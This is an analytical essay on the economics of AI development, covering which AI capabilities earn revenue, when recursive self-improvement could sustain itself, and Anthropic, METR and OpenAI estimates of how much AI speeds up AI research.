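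AI can save a firm time without raising its profit. If 100 employees each save an hour a week but the firm neither sells more nor employs fewer people, its profit doesn't change. Firms may also buy AI because they expect it to pay later, or because their executives insist on it. He et al. mention that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools. AI developers still earn revenue from such purchases, but a firm can quickly stop buying if the benefits don't appear.

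### Which partial capabilities pay for themselves

Programming is the partial capability with the strongest evidence of paying customers. If employers spent $856 a month on AI for each of two million programmers, the rate at He and colleagues' company, AI companies would take in $20.5 billion a year. That is slightly more than the $19.2 billion OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025, though AI companies would first have to pay for inference. Few employers are likely to spend that much yet, since this company put no limit on its employees' use of AI. Still, sales to programmers alone could plausibly fund a large part of a frontier AI company's research.

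Using AI to draft office documents, make logos and produce simple audio also seems to pay when someone can judge the result at a glance. The case is much weaker for complete design projects, and for any work where a hidden mistake is expensive and finding it takes nearly as long as doing the work.

It is harder to tell whether a range of capability costs more to build than it earns, because developers don't publish research costs by skill. At least one range did cost more than it earned at the time. Before ChatGPT, OpenAI's models could already write fluent text and simple programs, but sales came nowhere near covering the company's costs. Today a model that fails at five in six projects on the RLI could hardly recover its training costs from those projects alone. But programmers and office workers pay for the same model, and its progress at design costs Anthropic little extra if it comes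 from general training.

If dependable design work or robotics instead needed its own data and multibillion-dollar training runs, a developer would have to fund them from its coding revenue as long as the results were too unreliable or too expensive to check.

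## AI doing AI research: the developers' own payoff

A developer can benefit from a model that is good at AI research without selling it, by using the model in its own research. A model that made OpenAI's 2025 research spending of $19.2 billion 10% more productive would have been worth up to $1.9 billion to the company that year. A developer's staff can also use a model that customers would reject, because the staff know its weaknesses and can often check its work by running an experiment.

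The immediate gain is faster progress, which earns money only through later models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model earns $1 billion a month in profit until a rival matches it. If AI helps finish it three months sooner and rivals are no faster, the developer gains $3 billion. If rivals have equally good tools, every model arrives sooner and most of the gain goes to customers.

### When acceleration sustains itself

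Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as AI systems designing, building and training their own successors without people driving each step, according to Fortune (2026). In June the company said this hadn't happened yet. But AI can speed up its own development long before it does all the work. Even full automation doesn't guarantee that progress will keep speeding up, because improvements may become harder to find.

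Suppose a developer keeps the same staff and chips. Its first improvement takes 12 months, and each improvement makes research 20% faster. The table shows how many months each later improvement takes, depending on how much more work each one needs than the one before.

| Extra work for each improvement | First | Second | Third | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 11 | 10.1 | 5.5 |
| 20% | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
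| 30% | 12 | 13 | 14.1 | 24.7 |

Progress speeds up by itself only if each improvement raises research output by more than it raises the difficulty of the next one. The nuclear reactor in Yudkowsky's analogy has the same kind of threshold. In the first row, infinitely many improvements would fit into 12 years, so something would have to slow the process before the 12 years were up.

### An estimate of the loop's strength

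Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how close AI development is to this threshold. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs half as much training compute to reach the same capability. They assume that efficiency and research effort (staff, experiments and AI assistance combined) have each tripled every year. To keep up that pace, developers have therefore had to double their research effort each time efficiency doubled.

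Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. Acceleration can therefore sustain itself only if a model that is 4.5 points better at least doubles the research effort, which works out to about 15% per point.

The observed gain is smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, it would be 4% per point.

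The threshold is uncertain, but a value as low as about 7% per point, which would be below the 9%, is hard to believe. It follows from one estimate the paper cites, in which efficiency improves tenfold a year. That improvement alone would add 15 ECI points a year, which is roughly all the progress the index has recorded, so the growth in training compute would have contributed nothing.

The 9% is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. They cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. A company short of chips wouldn't do that unless it expected a benefit, but the share could still be small if it started out tiny.

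For the incremental path, it matters more that the loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research, which the paper calls narrow capabilities. Models could improve at these ever faster without improving any faster at most paid work. According to the paper, this is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration, because AI improves most easily at tasks that a computer can check. A developer could then see very rapid progress in its own laboratory while many of its customers noticed little.

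Such a burst may also end quickly. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process becomes free, training still costs $50 million, and further progress depends on the other process.

### Research as a set of tasks

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper, Benjamin Jones applies the task model to research. (He isn't the Jones of Jones and Tonetti.) The tasks include choosing a question, running experiments and analysing the results. He cites estimates that bottlenecks among these tasks in the median scientific field are about as strong as in the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5.

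In his main example, machines, from microscopes to computers, initially account for a third of research spending. The table shows how much faster research could go on the same budget if machines became infinitely productive at everything they did.

| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Highest possible rate of progress |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times the old rate |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
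| 90% | 225 times |

The number of tasks that AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them. Jones points out that his computer takes a minute to do a large regression calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

He expects the largest gains in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design. AI research looks like software design but needs enormous numbers of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, and that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models.

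Suppose AI did all of the researchers' work instantly and for free, while the other two-thirds of spending, mostly on compute, became no more productive. With an elasticity of 0.5, progress per dollar would rise by a factor of 1/(2/3)², or 2.25. That would be very valuable to a developer in a close race, but it is far from an explosion. The limit would be higher if AI researchers could learn more from each experiment, but nobody has measured how much more.

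### What the developers measure

Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a model that overrates Claude's contribution would inflate the result. The share also doesn't measure how much Claude speeds up research. In the task model, if Claude did 26% of the tasks for free and the staff moved to the rest, output would rise by at most 83%. If those tasks still needed a lot of supervision, output would rise by much less.

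The amount of code written is an even less reliable measure of productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced about eight times as much code as before the company introduced coding agents. The Decoder reports that Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. The fourfold estimate comes from a March survey of 130 employees, and Anthropic thinks it is a little high too.

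Suppose an engineer spends half her time writing code and half deciding what to build, and every project needs both. If writing code took no time, she could finish twice as many projects. With the same amount of code per project, she would write only twice as much code. An eightfold rise means either that projects now use more code or that writing it can replace some of the thinking, for example by testing many ideas instead of carefully choosing one. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to infer the effect on research speed from Anthropic's eightfold figure, but notes that some colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

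The most useful measure is how quickly the models improve. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold at about twice the rate of progress the company would expect without substantial help from AI. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). It also lowered its confidence in that judgement because its models had begun to reach the maximum scores on the tests used to make it.

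METR later estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration, based on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR thinks the August report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

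METR compares the present with the past, while Anthropic's threshold compares it with a world without AI's help, so these numbers don't settle whether Anthropic has crossed it. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without that help would be about 1.2. The actual pace is 1.6 times that, below the threshold. If the pace tripled, the top of METR's range, the same calculation gives 2.1, above the threshold. Counting the help AI already gave before October 2025 would raise both ratios. Ajeya Cotra of METR believes Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, according to thezvi. KultureGeek's *Anthropic estime que Claude pourrait bientôt s'auto-améliorer... en partie* reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus says only that it may do so soon.

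METR also lists reasons why its estimate could be too high. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and the index Anthropic uses consists of tasks that are easy to check. Epoch's public index shows no similar acceleration over the past year. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's version includes more coding and agentic tasks, while Epoch's depends more on advanced mathematics. If so, one would expect a narrow acceleration to produce this difference between the two indexes.

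In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, this doubling would meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition if the newer model scored less than 4.5 ECI points above Mythos 5. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because employees answered with little thought and saving one person time doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

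People still direct the research. METR found that Anthropic's staff mostly use AI as an assistant and, according to co-founder Sam McCandlish, concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish also defends removing so much evidence from the published report. He says that revealing what drives the speedup would be commercially harmful and would help others go faster. Both reasons suggest that Anthropic considers the methods valuable.

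### OpenAI's research intern and an outside test

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's own measurements, the system met that definition. But Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

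Naam estimates that OpenAI's models reliably complete only 16-minute tasks, and he found little improvement on the company's real research tasks. The intern sounds far more capable than that. Both accounts can be true if the intern sometimes completes a task that takes days but often needs help with a much shorter one. A developer can still benefit from such a system, because its researchers can discard failed attempts with little loss when an experiment quickly shows whether an idea works.

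Kirgis and colleagues tested a more open-ended kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions went similarly. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, and both companies have since released better models. But the agents failed after the engineering was done, in the part of research that staff at both companies still do themselves.

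### Whether the money should go to research

Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement ("closing the loop"), and that it will lose to its rivals without it. A company selling shares has legal reasons to warn investors about anything that could ruin it, so such a warning is weaker evidence of its plans than its spending is.

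Anthropic's use of compute suggests it expects a high return on research. In the first half of 2026, each dollar of compute for paying customers brought in nearly $7 of revenue, yet Anthropic kept most of its compute for training, research and its own use of Claude, even though customers wanted more. Anthropic presumably expected a dollar of compute to be worth more in research than in extra sales. But the extra sales might have brought in much less than $7 per dollar, and much of the research was ordinary work on the next product. The accounts don't show how much Anthropic spent on having AI do research.

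Epoch AI argued in 2025 that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary work throughout the economy, not from automating research. The sizes of the two labor markets support this. If research and development takes about 3% of world output, the share Jones uses, and two-thirds of that goes to pay, researchers earn about $2.4 trillion a year, compared with about $59 trillion for all workers.

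One reply is that research can be worth far more than researchers are paid. That is true for society, but innovators usually keep only a small share of the benefits. The reply is stronger for a developer's research on its own models, which contributes directly to the products it sells. For example, if broad automation would eventually earn a developer $100 billion a year, reaching it a year sooner would be worth up to $100 billion, several times OpenAI's research budget for 2025.

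That reply assumes progress in AI research carries over to ordinary work. If the acceleration is narrow, a developer could get much better at training models to write code and still lack the data or methods to train them for nursing or managing a building site. Cunningham and colleagues leave open the possibility that a narrow system would discover a more general way of learning, in which case the benefits could spread quickly.

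If Epoch is right, developers should spend more on making models reliable at ordinary jobs, adapting them to each trade and building robots. Customers could pay for many of those steps as they arrived. If the research loop is the better investment, developers should spend more on experiments and on models they keep for themselves. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic came from unreleased models. Investors couldn't judge such models by sales, so they would have to trust the developer's own measurements or wait for the next product.

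So far developers haven't had to choose between building AI that sells well and building AI that speeds up research, because coding agents do both. Revenue from programmers pays for more chips, which the developer can use to train a better coding agent. The choice will become harder if the abilities needed to speed up research further differ from the ones customers want.
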